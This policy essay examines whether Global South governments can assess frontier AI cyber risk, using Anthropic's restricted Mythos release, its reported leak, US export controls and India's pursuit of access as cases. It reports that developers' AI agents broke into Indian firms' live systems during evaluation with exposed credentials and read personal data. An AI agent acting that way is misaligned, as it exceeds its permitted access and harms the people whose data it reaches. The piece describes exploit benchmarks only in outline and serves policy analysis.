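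Seventeen of the score's indicators cover government policy on inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour, safety, and the state's own use of AI. For each, local researchers recorded whether a policy existed, whether it was binding, and whether it had a responsible body, a plan, a budget and a way of monitoring results. Five more indicators cover the work of civil society groups, and fifteen cover wider conditions in the country. A government then loses points if there is credible evidence that it has used AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

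Of the 135 governments, 126 show some commitment to responsible AI on paper. But where a policy was active, there was evidence of implementation in 66% of cases in the North and 45% in the South. Binding instruments covered 58% of cases in the North and 22% in the South. These percentages exclude areas where a country has no policy. Southern countries have fewer policies, and the ones they have are less likely to be binding.

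Much of the North's lead in binding law comes from the EU's AI Act, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition of the index. An EU member with few AI lawyers gets the same binding rules as France or Germany, while Ghana or Peru has to write its own.

The index is only a rough guide to countries' capacity to regulate frontier AI. It covers subjects such as workers' rights, gender and the environment, which have little to do with hacking, and its data end in September 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it does show how often governments make an AI policy enforceable, and a rule on frontier models would need the same kind of work.

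Two forewords to the index explain the South's low scores differently. Robert Opp, of the United Nations Development Programme, attributes them to weak bargaining power and to shortages of infrastructure, money, testing skills and institutional capacity. Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes them almost entirely to weak bargaining power. He points out that Peru has one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, and that Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them. In his view, such countries know how to write laws but must regulate technology they depend on and cannot replace.

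Dhar's explanation fits frontier models well, because even a good law gives Peru little leverage over a developer in California. It fits duties on local banks, hospitals and ministries less well, because failures there are more likely to come from a lack of staff, money or political will.

South Africa had trouble drafting its national AI policy. Its communications department published a draft in the official gazette on 10 April 2026, three days after Anthropic opened Project Glasswing. Readers soon found that key academic citations in it did not exist. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) recounts that officials had used AI to write the draft and the model had made up the citations. The government later withdrew the document.

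The episode is good evidence that nobody with the time and knowledge to check the references did so before publication. It is weaker evidence that South Africa lacks capacity overall, since the country has strong universities and a long-established legal profession. Careless use of AI is also not limited to poorer governments. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, found that officials' access to AI tools is growing faster than formal guidance on how to use them. But a ministry with only a few AI specialists is less likely to catch the mistakes.

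Countries in the Global North also have much left to do, with an average score of 55 out of 100. Worldwide, fewer than one in five governments requires disclosure of the algorithms the state uses, and only 28 of the 135 countries have independent oversight bodies. Adams and colleagues found that activity was most widespread in AI literacy, with programmes or policies in 106 countries. Teaching people about AI is politically easier than creating a body that can investigate a ministry.

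### Basic cyber defence

Cyber defence is the oldest part of the gap, and the most relevant to a country that never gets to test a frontier model. According to the World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today*, published in November 2026, 77% of the developing economies with high financial-sector risk also have weak cyber defences. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), in Ghana's The New Statesman, compares this with 12% for high-income countries.

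The newspaper attributes both numbers to the World Bank's 2025 report on finance and prosperity. The 77% more likely comes from the next edition, *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026), because its web page has the same chart as the Bank's November article.

The two figures don't show that developing countries are six times as likely to have weak defences, because they cover different kinds of groups. The 77% refers only to developing economies whose financial sectors were already in the high-risk group, most of them lower-income countries in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan, Pakistan and sub-Saharan Africa. The 12% refers to high-income countries in general. If 20 out of 100 developing economies were high-risk, the 77% would mean that about 15 of those 20 had weak defences, and it would not cover the other 80. A fair comparison would need the share of all developing economies with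 weak defences, or the share among high-income countries with risky financial sectors.

The 77% figure does show that the two weaknesses tend to occur together. A bank with little spare capital is less able to absorb the cost of an attack, and its government may be less able to help. The International Monetary Fund warned in January 2026 that limited supervisory capacity leaves many countries' cyber rules out of date, according to Channel Africa's *IMF urges stronger cyber risk rules as digital finance expands across Africa* (2026).

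Spending differs even more. MEA Tech Watch, summarising a World Bank article, puts cybersecurity spending at about $1 per person in countries such as India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Small poor countries are in a much worse position than India even if they spend the same amount per person, because a national response team or a test laboratory costs much the same whether it serves ten million people or a billion. At $1 per person, India would spend about $1.4 billion and Mexico about $130 million. A country of ten million people would have $10 million for all its cybersecurity, less than a tenth of the £100 million that Britain initially put into its AI taskforce.

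Many countries are still building basic cybersecurity institutions. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) describes projects that set up national incident response teams in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone, and improved the one in Rwanda. These teams receive reports of attacks, warn other organisations and help restore systems. A country without such a team has no obvious contact to receive warnings about newly discovered flaws, even when those warnings come early.

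Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a major cyber incident in 2022, and its losses reached as much as 2.4% of GDP, according to the World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale*. This happened well before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves.

Countries can also improve within a decade. Between 2014 and 2023, with support from the Bank, Ghana adopted a national cybersecurity plan, created a dedicated authority and strengthened its response team. It now ranks third in Africa on the cybersecurity index of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. This ranking does not prove that attacks in Ghana do less harm, because countries score points on the index for having the kinds of institutions that Ghana had just built. The number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 76 in 2018 to 136 in 2024.

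Confidence surveys are a poor measure of a country's cyber defences. In a 2026 World Economic Forum survey, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, against 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Middle East and North Africa region includes both wealthy Gulf states and some of the poorer countries that the World Bank considers most at risk, so its average hides large differences between countries. Among all respondents, 31% doubted their country's ability to respond to a major cyber incident, up from 26% a year earlier.

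### What the indices leave out

Researchers who rely on public documents can mistake a lack of published evidence for a lack of capacity. In the World Internet Conference study, a "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Governments differ in how much they publish and how well their websites work. Intelligence agencies, which are usually larger in rich countries, may test models or look for software flaws without publishing anything. If poorer countries keep worse public records, the gap would look wider than it is, while secrecy in rich countries would make it look narrower. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

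The researchers also gave no credit for general cybersecurity or data protection rules unless these explicitly addressed AI, which excludes much of the law that matters for cyber governance. A country could require every bank to report a serious cyberattack within hours and still get no credit for AI incident reporting, even though the law would cover a serious attack by an AI agent.

A country can also look better prepared on paper than it is. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then rate the country at one of five stages on each subject. A national awareness campaign can raise the rating even if few people heard it or understood its language.

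Albayaydh and Flechais's main example is Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. But a domestic worker in Amman may not know that a camera is sending video of her to her employer's phone, or where she could complain. An assessor should therefore ask the people a rule is meant to protect whether it works. The evidence comes from household devices, so it does not show that Jordan's banks or power companies are badly defended.

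Indices of AI readiness also often disagree. A comparison cited by Albayaydh and Flechais found average correlations of only 33% to 47% between seven leading ones. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, countries' scores on one index account for roughly 11% to 22% of the variation in their scores on another. A difference of a few places between two countries therefore means very little, though a difference as large as 55 against 27 is harder to dismiss.

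The scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars in donor spending across the Global South, according to Albayaydh and Flechais. A government that wants this money has good reason to produce the strategies and agencies that assessors can easily see. Albayaydh and Flechais also cite case studies from Uganda, in which national institutions had progressed further than implementation on the ground.

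## The case for restricting access to a few trusted testers

Most governments could not have tested Claude Mythos Preview well if Anthropic had given it to them in April 2026. Supporters of restricted access argue that these governments were safer without it. They think a model that could help hackers should go first to a small group of vetted users who can repair widely used software, and to others once those repairs and safeguards are in place.

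Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials have all defended versions of this view, though they disagree about how small the group should be. Some people who gained nothing from the restriction also support it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", though he was not a partner in the project and could not use the model.

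### The argument step by step

A model that can find a software flaw for people who will repair it can also find it for people who want to exploit it, so it is hard to build a filter that stops attackers without also blocking defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes these capabilities as both dangerous in the wrong hands and "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software".

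Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research site, reports two tests of this ability. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an attack. Mythos built attacks that could run arbitrary code inside V8 for 21 of the flaws, while no other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. ExploitGym's standard setting switches off some defences, so these figures do not measure the success rate against a fully protected computer.

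Some people suspected exaggeration. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the company would lose credibility if the threats did not materialise. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he looked up one of the reported flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a recent fix in 27-year-old code. His finding and the UK institute's tests make the first step the best supported part of the argument.

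Each additional user of a model raises the risk that it will be stolen or misused. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n people, or about 18% for 200 people, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk per person, but adding enough people can cancel the benefit.

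A small group of testers can protect many people if it includes the makers of widely used software. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox. Someone in Nairobi or Lima gets those repairs by installing the update, without needing access to Mythos. Security companies can also extend protection to many people. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that network providers can block likely attack routes for their customers while a software maker is still preparing the repair.

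Supporters conclude that these companies should have a head start because a defender has to repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on 7 April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. By this reasoning, a country with no access is better off than it would be if everyone had access.

Marcelo Crespo, who coordinates a law course at ESPM in Brazil, defended restricted release in *Claude Mythos*. He compared it to the rules for aviation and nuclear power, where operators must show that a system is safe before they use it widely. But unlike airlines, which do not certify their own aircraft, Anthropic decided for itself how to release Mythos. Crespo also wants mandatory independent validation of models.

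### What has to be true for the head start to work

The head start has to last long enough for people to make and install fixes, and it ends when attackers get a comparable model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, former US defence official Matthew Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Counting from 7 April, Chinese developers would have matched Mythos Preview between July and December 2026. These rough estimates suggest that most of the original head start is over, though each newer restricted model begins another.

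More time also helps less if testers find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. By early June, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. Much of that work falls on the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours every day on security reports. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but the credits do not pay for a maintainer's time.

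The access list also has to cover the software the world depends on. The head start protects a country's imported software better than its own, because Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows for every country at once but can't fix a tax portal that a local contractor wrote for one ministry. Such a portal would also rarely meet Anthropic's informal test, which is whether an attack could affect 100 million people.

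Finally, the repairs have to reach the computers that need them. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw on any computer that has not yet installed the patch. ExploitBench tested nearly this situation by giving models the patch. This strengthens the case for keeping such a model from attackers, but it also means the benefits are uneven. If poorer countries install updates more slowly, they gain less from the head start and are in more danger when it ends.

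### The reported leak of Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos may have failed on the day the model was announced. In April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since that day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

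The group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity purposes (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond a supplier's systems (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). The details all come from Bloomberg, which cited documents and one person familiar with the matter.

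David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the forum users' success. The reports describe people using a model on someone else's computers, which a developer can stop once it notices, rather than stealing the model's weights, which nobody could reverse.

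US officials concluded that the group should stay small. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the original 50, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials cited security, and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The worry about computing power is unrelated to leaks, since a government that wants more of the model for itself has a reason to oppose new users however trustworthy they are.

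The leak argument also gets weaker as the group grows. With the illustrative 0.1% risk per person, 50 more people raise the chance of a leak by four percentage points in a group of 200, but by only about a quarter of a point in a group of 3,000. If thousands of people at large American companies already have access, a few dozen staff at national cyber agencies in Kenya or Indonesia would add very little risk. An agency with poor security would add more, so a developer still has good reason to check how applicants protect their accounts, but much less reason to exclude all of them.

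### Who should choose the testers

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos without any public authority. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required it to restrict the model or stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. UN Today adds that the company acted without international oversight or national accountability.

A company needs no mandate to decline to sell a product, but Anthropic also decided which banks, hospitals and power companies could look for their own weaknesses first. Governments usually answer to the public for decisions like that. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than others. It asks who sets the access tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what an excluded applicant can do.

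OpenAI partly shares this objection. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred identity checks and objective criteria, which it hoped to automate, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But it initially limited its most permissive model to a smaller vetted group.

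Anthropic has proposed handing over some of the responsibility. In April it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent legal process based on technical facts. Just Security wants regulators to have the power to test a model before release and pause it if the likely harm is too great.

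The US government now helps choose the testers, but outsiders can see little of how it does so. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers and the government together select "trusted partners" for early access. A classified test determines which models the order covers. A later Just Security analysis notes that the order never defines a trusted partner or specifies how long early access lasts. Anthropic's rules for applicants, published in October, are clearer.

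A company's lack of a public mandate is a strong objection to letting it choose the testers, but not to restricting access. A public body could run the same kind of programme with published criteria and a right of appeal. If that body were an American agency, other countries would still want a say, because it would have no mandate from Kenya or Brazil either.

### What happens when another developer does not hold back

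Restriction by one company works only until another releases a similar model. Just Security asks what would happen if the next developer preferred rapid release, or published its model's weights as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. The US framework offers little protection against this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, and quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it was never going to be the right tool for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen.

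Supporters of restriction can argue that defenders need a head start. That is a convincing reason to delay wider access by some months, but not to keep the group of testers small until a rival catches up, because defenders outside the group would then face the new attacks with no practice.

Ferren accepts the same premise but wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some attackers get them too. He and the White House disagree largely about what is in short supply. A small group can do most of the work of repairing a few hundred widely used programs, but far more people need access once the main task becomes installing updates and checking local systems. Anthropic's June estimate of hundreds of thousands of users suggests that this shift had begun.

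Safeguards are the other condition for wider release. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, but acknowledged that someone would probably find a general way round them eventually. The company had evidently decided that it could accept some misuse. Any developer that plans to end a restriction will have to make a similar judgement.

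### Alliances and nationality

Anthropic's reasons for Glasswing were partly geopolitical. In its announcement, the company warned that AI could strengthen "adversaries of the United States and its allies" and argued that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Nearly all the countries later named as having partners were American allies, with India the main exception.

Supporters can reply that much of the world's most important software comes from the United States and its allies, so a list based on risk alone would look similar. But a list based only on how heavily people rely on each company's products would include Huawei, the Chinese company that built much of the equipment in Africa's mobile networks. No public report names Huawei as a partner. An American developer could reasonably fear that China's government would use the model for attacks, and in that case a country's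 alliances are a rough measure of risk. That fear doesn't justify making a water company in Ghana wait longer than one in Spain.

The US order of 12 June, which barred every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, went much further than vetting users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Under a vetting programme, access depends on who a user is, what they plan to do and how well they protect their account. A ban by nationality excludes most of the world regardless of these factors, so the argument for a head start is not enough to justify it.

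Justifying such a ban requires at least three further premises, one of which is that nationality predicts misuse better than individual checks do. The administration's fear of military intelligence users in China and Russia is a reason to exclude those users, but it is hardly a reason to exclude a Canadian bank. The reports on the April leak also do not suggest that a nationality rule would have prevented it.

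The ban must also be enforceable, and foreigners must be unable to get the same help elsewhere. The Indian column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, in Business Standard, notes that US officials seem to assume that developers will comply, the technology will not leak and nobody will copy it, and calls these "fairly stringent assumptions". In June the order cut off Americans too, and Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker public models could find the same flaws.

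The remaining premise, that the United States loses little when foreign defenders lose access, is doubtful even if only American interests count. If Samsung's engineers in South Korea cannot use the model, repairs to Americans' phones may take longer. Ferren reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

A government that wanted to keep an advantage over other countries could still defend the ban. The June executive order refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort" and to global AI dominance. But such a government could no longer use the best argument for restriction, that a few well-chosen users can make everyone safer. It would be protecting its own systems first, and other countries would have reason to treat the policy as competition.

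Other governments may copy the approach. According to Business Standard, China's commerce ministry has met large technology companies to discuss limiting exports of their best models. If both countries adopt such limits, a state without a frontier developer could lose access to American and Chinese models alike. The American terms also look unsettled. OpenAI accepted government vetting of its first GPT-5.6 users but said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

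## The case for giving the Global South early warning, access and a say

A small group of trusted testers can make software safer for people in countries that had no part in choosing the group. One can accept this and still argue that a state whose banks and hospitals run the affected software is entitled to learn of the danger early and to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Why exposure might create an entitlement

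The argument starts from the ordinary moral rule that anyone who creates a danger for other people should warn them, because they can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. A developer that builds a model able to break into common software creates a danger for everyone who runs that software, including people who will never buy the model. A warning is a small burden on the developer compared with the losses it could prevent. States accepted a duty of this kind after the Chernobyl disaster, in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

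The Global South's claim to a say depends on who bears the losses. The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) quotes International Monetary Fund officials who warned that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defences". If a company in San Francisco decides what risk is acceptable and much of the damage falls in Dhaka or Lagos, the company may accept more risk than people there would.

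On 15 October 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, announced that AI developers had told it their agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents used passwords and keys that the organisations had left exposed, and read business records, including personal data. A defender of Anthropic could argue that the company reduced the danger by holding Mythos back and that attackers are to blame for attacks, but this defence fails when a developer's own systems break in.

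The agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. In one case, agents working with data from an American company reached an IT firm in Noida that did back-office work for it. None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions, and the government found out only because the developers discovered them in internal reviews and chose to report them. An official said the damage was fairly limited because the reports came in time, which is a good argument for warnings that don't depend on the developers' goodwill.

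Tuhu Nugraha, in Modern Diplomacy, describes two asymmetries between the countries that develop and test frontier models and most of the Global South. The first is an asymmetry of preparedness, because risks can spread worldwide while only a few actors have early warning, testing access and evaluation capacity. The second is an asymmetry of representation, because Southern countries take part as users or markets and have little influence over where to set thresholds or how to judge trade-offs. The systems they import therefore reflect other people's assumptions about acceptable risk and about how well local regulators work.

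The two asymmetries need different remedies, because a government could receive every briefing on time and still have no influence over a threshold. Nugraha focuses mostly on preparedness, proposing limited testing partnerships, shared intelligence and readiness exercises, starting with finance, energy, telecommunications, public administration and digital identity. He also proposes that Southern states bargain together through a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement".

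*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) supports his point about representation. Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered economic and social marginalisation. They argue that the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are gaining influence abroad although most Global Majority countries had no part in them.

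A comparison of EU law with the African Union's 2024 AI strategy suggests that it matters who writes AI policy. EU law sorts AI systems by severity of risk. The African strategy groups risks by kind: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. African governments evidently had different harms in mind. The comparison is weaker evidence about hacking, since hospitals in Accra and Berlin are equally keen to avoid ransomware attacks. Disagreements over cyber thresholds are more likely to concern timing, such as how many months poorly staffed organisations need for repairs before a model goes on sale.

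Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that representation is worth much by itself. In *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), they write that the anchor of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". A country can sign a declaration without being able to evaluate a model, regulate what its ministries buy, build datasets or obtain computing power. They treat capability as the main explanation of a government's behaviour because it limits its choices, and many states adopt foreign rules because they lack the means to write and enforce their own. Their proposals include international funding for capacity building, contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier, and obligations that weaker states can phase in.

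This conclusion suits China, which offers developing countries digital infrastructure and open models. It is still a plausible explanation of why those countries have so little influence despite holding so many seats.

### Four separate claims

People who demand "access" or "inclusion" often combine four claims that ask for very different things.

| Claim | What the developer would have to do | What the state would have to do |
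|---|---|---|
| A right to warning | Tell a named contact about dangerous new abilities, serious flaws and intrusions by its own agents | Run a response team that can keep a secret and reach the organisations at risk |
| A right to test | Hand over the model before release, with safeguards lowered and enough time to examine it | Employ evaluators, provide secure premises and accept confidentiality rules |
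| A right to use the model for defence | Admit the state's defenders to a trusted access programme and keep the service running | Pass security checks, decide which code and data may leave the country, and repair what the model finds |
| A right to vote on thresholds | Accept limits that it did not set alone | Form a position, defend it with evidence and agree with other states on how to count votes |

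Of the three measures, a right to early warning would require the least from both sides. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In recommended that developers promptly notify it and any affected organisation when an agent touches a real system. Indian organisations already have to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, but that rule did not help here because they had not noticed the intrusions. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that agents reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, so a prompt warning after the first intrusion might have prevented the next.

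Warnings about unrepaired flaws are more dangerous to share than warnings about a model's abilities, because every extra recipient could leak the details or exploit the flaws. Under a workable right to warning, whoever can repair a flaw would probably receive the technical details, and other states would learn which services to isolate or monitor until the repair is ready.

Membership of existing international groups also affects which countries are briefed. Anthropic promised the Financial Stability Board a briefing for regulators from G20 countries, which include Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa but not Bangladesh or Kenya.

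A right to test would let a state check what the developer tells it, but few states have the staff to run the tests. Using a model for defence takes less expertise, though the state has to trust a foreign company with its code. A vote on thresholds would require a new institution, since no worldwide body can impose them on developers.

The claims also have different grounds. Exposure to the danger is enough to justify warning a state, even a badly run one, because its citizens need protection however their government behaves. A developer can reasonably ask whether a government will keep the model safe before letting it use the model directly. A developer with good reason to refuse a ministry the model should therefore still warn it of the danger.

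### India's path to access

Indian companies were asking for access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos* names the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs. Vijay Shekhar Sharma, who runs One97, said Anthropic had asked what his company would do with the model.

The National Payments Corporation of India, the country's payment authority, also sought early access, along with a few banks. NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos* reports that this was difficult because Mythos ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, while a 2018 rule of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires payment companies to store transaction data only in India. To learn about the risks, the Reserve Bank consulted the Bank of England and the US Federal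 Reserve, which had no access either.

On 23 April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met India's commercial banks. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting on AI-linked* (2026). She asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response, and told banks to engage the best available specialists and report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately. She also proposed that banks and agencies share threat information in real time, which, like the other measures, did not require access to Mythos.

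Sitharaman also wanted access. Days later she said the IT ministry was talking to the US government, Anthropic and companies involved in early testing, according to Outlook Business's *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

The Indian Express' editorial *Mythos challenge* questioned whether one company should decide who gets such models early. It argued that India must have a seat in global AI governance because it is one of the biggest markets for AI and its consumers' data feed the models. Bhutan could not make this argument because it lacks India's bargaining power, but the argument from exposure applies to it as much as to India. The Indian government was more cautious than the editorial. In late June, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said it was "not yet time" to regulate the sector, according to Hindustan Times' *US assures India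 technology access won't be revoked once granted*.

Anthropic included India when it expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June. The IT ministry and the software industry body Nasscom had met the company weeks earlier to ask for access, according to Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost*. The article also reported that CERT-In and three other state bodies, which deal with cybercrime, critical infrastructure and telecom fraud, had received Mythos. Metro Vaartha reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations, public and private combined, had access.

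Those reports look premature, at least for CERT-In. On 13 July, Krishnan said that access was still being negotiated and that CERT-In was rehearsing with other models (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, from the news agency IANS, 2026). Officials put these models at 60–70% of Mythos's capability but gave no test results to support the figure.

Anthropic may have selected the agencies in June but not connected them before the US order of 12 June. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports a similar case, in which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited and then learned that access was no longer possible. Another possibility is that Krishnan meant the newer Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that only the original Glasswing participants could use that model in early July. Other Indian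 organisations may therefore have kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

By November, CERT-In had "recently" received Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. It was running only small experiments because officials did not want to expose government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers. Anthropic had announced in August that Indian customers would be able to run Claude on servers in India, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*. A similar arrangement for Mythos would partly address this concern, though Anthropic would still control the model.

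The Reserve Bank of India got less. In June it ordered banks and other financial firms to assess their weaknesses and adopt an action plan by the end of the month. *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps, draw action plan* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that firms were still waiting for Anthropic's approval to use Mythos. Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* reports that a deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank was fully prepared and would coordinate with the government once details of the participating companies emerged. This suggests that the bank didn't yet know which companies had the model.

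Indian authorities consulted other central banks, received voluntary reports of intrusions and, about seven months after the April announcement, obtained a defensive tool for one agency. No public report shows that the Reserve Bank received Mythos, or that any Indian body tested its safeguards or influenced a threshold.

### Whether India's market brought access

A large market was neither necessary nor enough for access. India was the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude in April 2026, which gave the company an obvious reason to keep its Indian customers happy. But New Zealand, with about five million people, was on the June list too, while ENISA lost its invitation although the EU's economy is several times the size of India's. India's large market also did not protect it from the June order, which, as Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* complains,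 treated a bank in Mumbai like a hospital in Nairobi or a university in Berlin.

India also had an advantage because its software companies supply banks in many countries, and Anthropic prefers vendors whose products others depend on. In May, for example, Infosys was checking its widely used Finacle banking software for flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

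India had also moved closer to Washington in February by joining Pax Silica, a US-led group for chips, critical minerals and AI supply chains designed as a counterweight to China. At the group's June summit, US officials assured Krishnan that they would not cut off technology they had already provided, according to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*. Krishnan said India would have to wait and see. His caution was reasonable. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls days later, it reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

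Just Security describes India as an in-between partner in US export licensing, with less access and slower approvals than the closest allies. That would explain why India made the list but CERT-In waited until autumn. With only one Southern country on the list, nobody can separate the effect of India's market from that of its software industry or diplomacy. Most likely, Anthropic listened to India because of its market, and the access also needed the US government's consent.

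Smaller states can copy India's diplomacy but not its market or software companies. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined Pax Silica at the June summit, but so far no public report shows an organisation from any of them receiving Mythos. Joining a group aimed at China also has a drawback for countries that trade heavily with China.

Indian commentators were dissatisfied with the bargain too. Nikhil Narendran, of the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should ask to be treated as an ally, or at least for a transparent framework. An allied tier would help India but not Kenya, while published criteria would help both. Anthropic's October application rules are a step towards such criteria, although they cover only use of the model.

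### State misuse, divided interests and empty seats

A government could use a hacking model against journalists, opposition parties or a neighbouring country. The US issued its 12 June order out of fear of foreign military and intelligence users, according to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’*. Defence and espionage can be hard to separate. For example, India's centre for protecting critical infrastructure, one of the bodies that reportedly received Mythos in June, is part of the National Technical Research Organisation, a technical intelligence agency.

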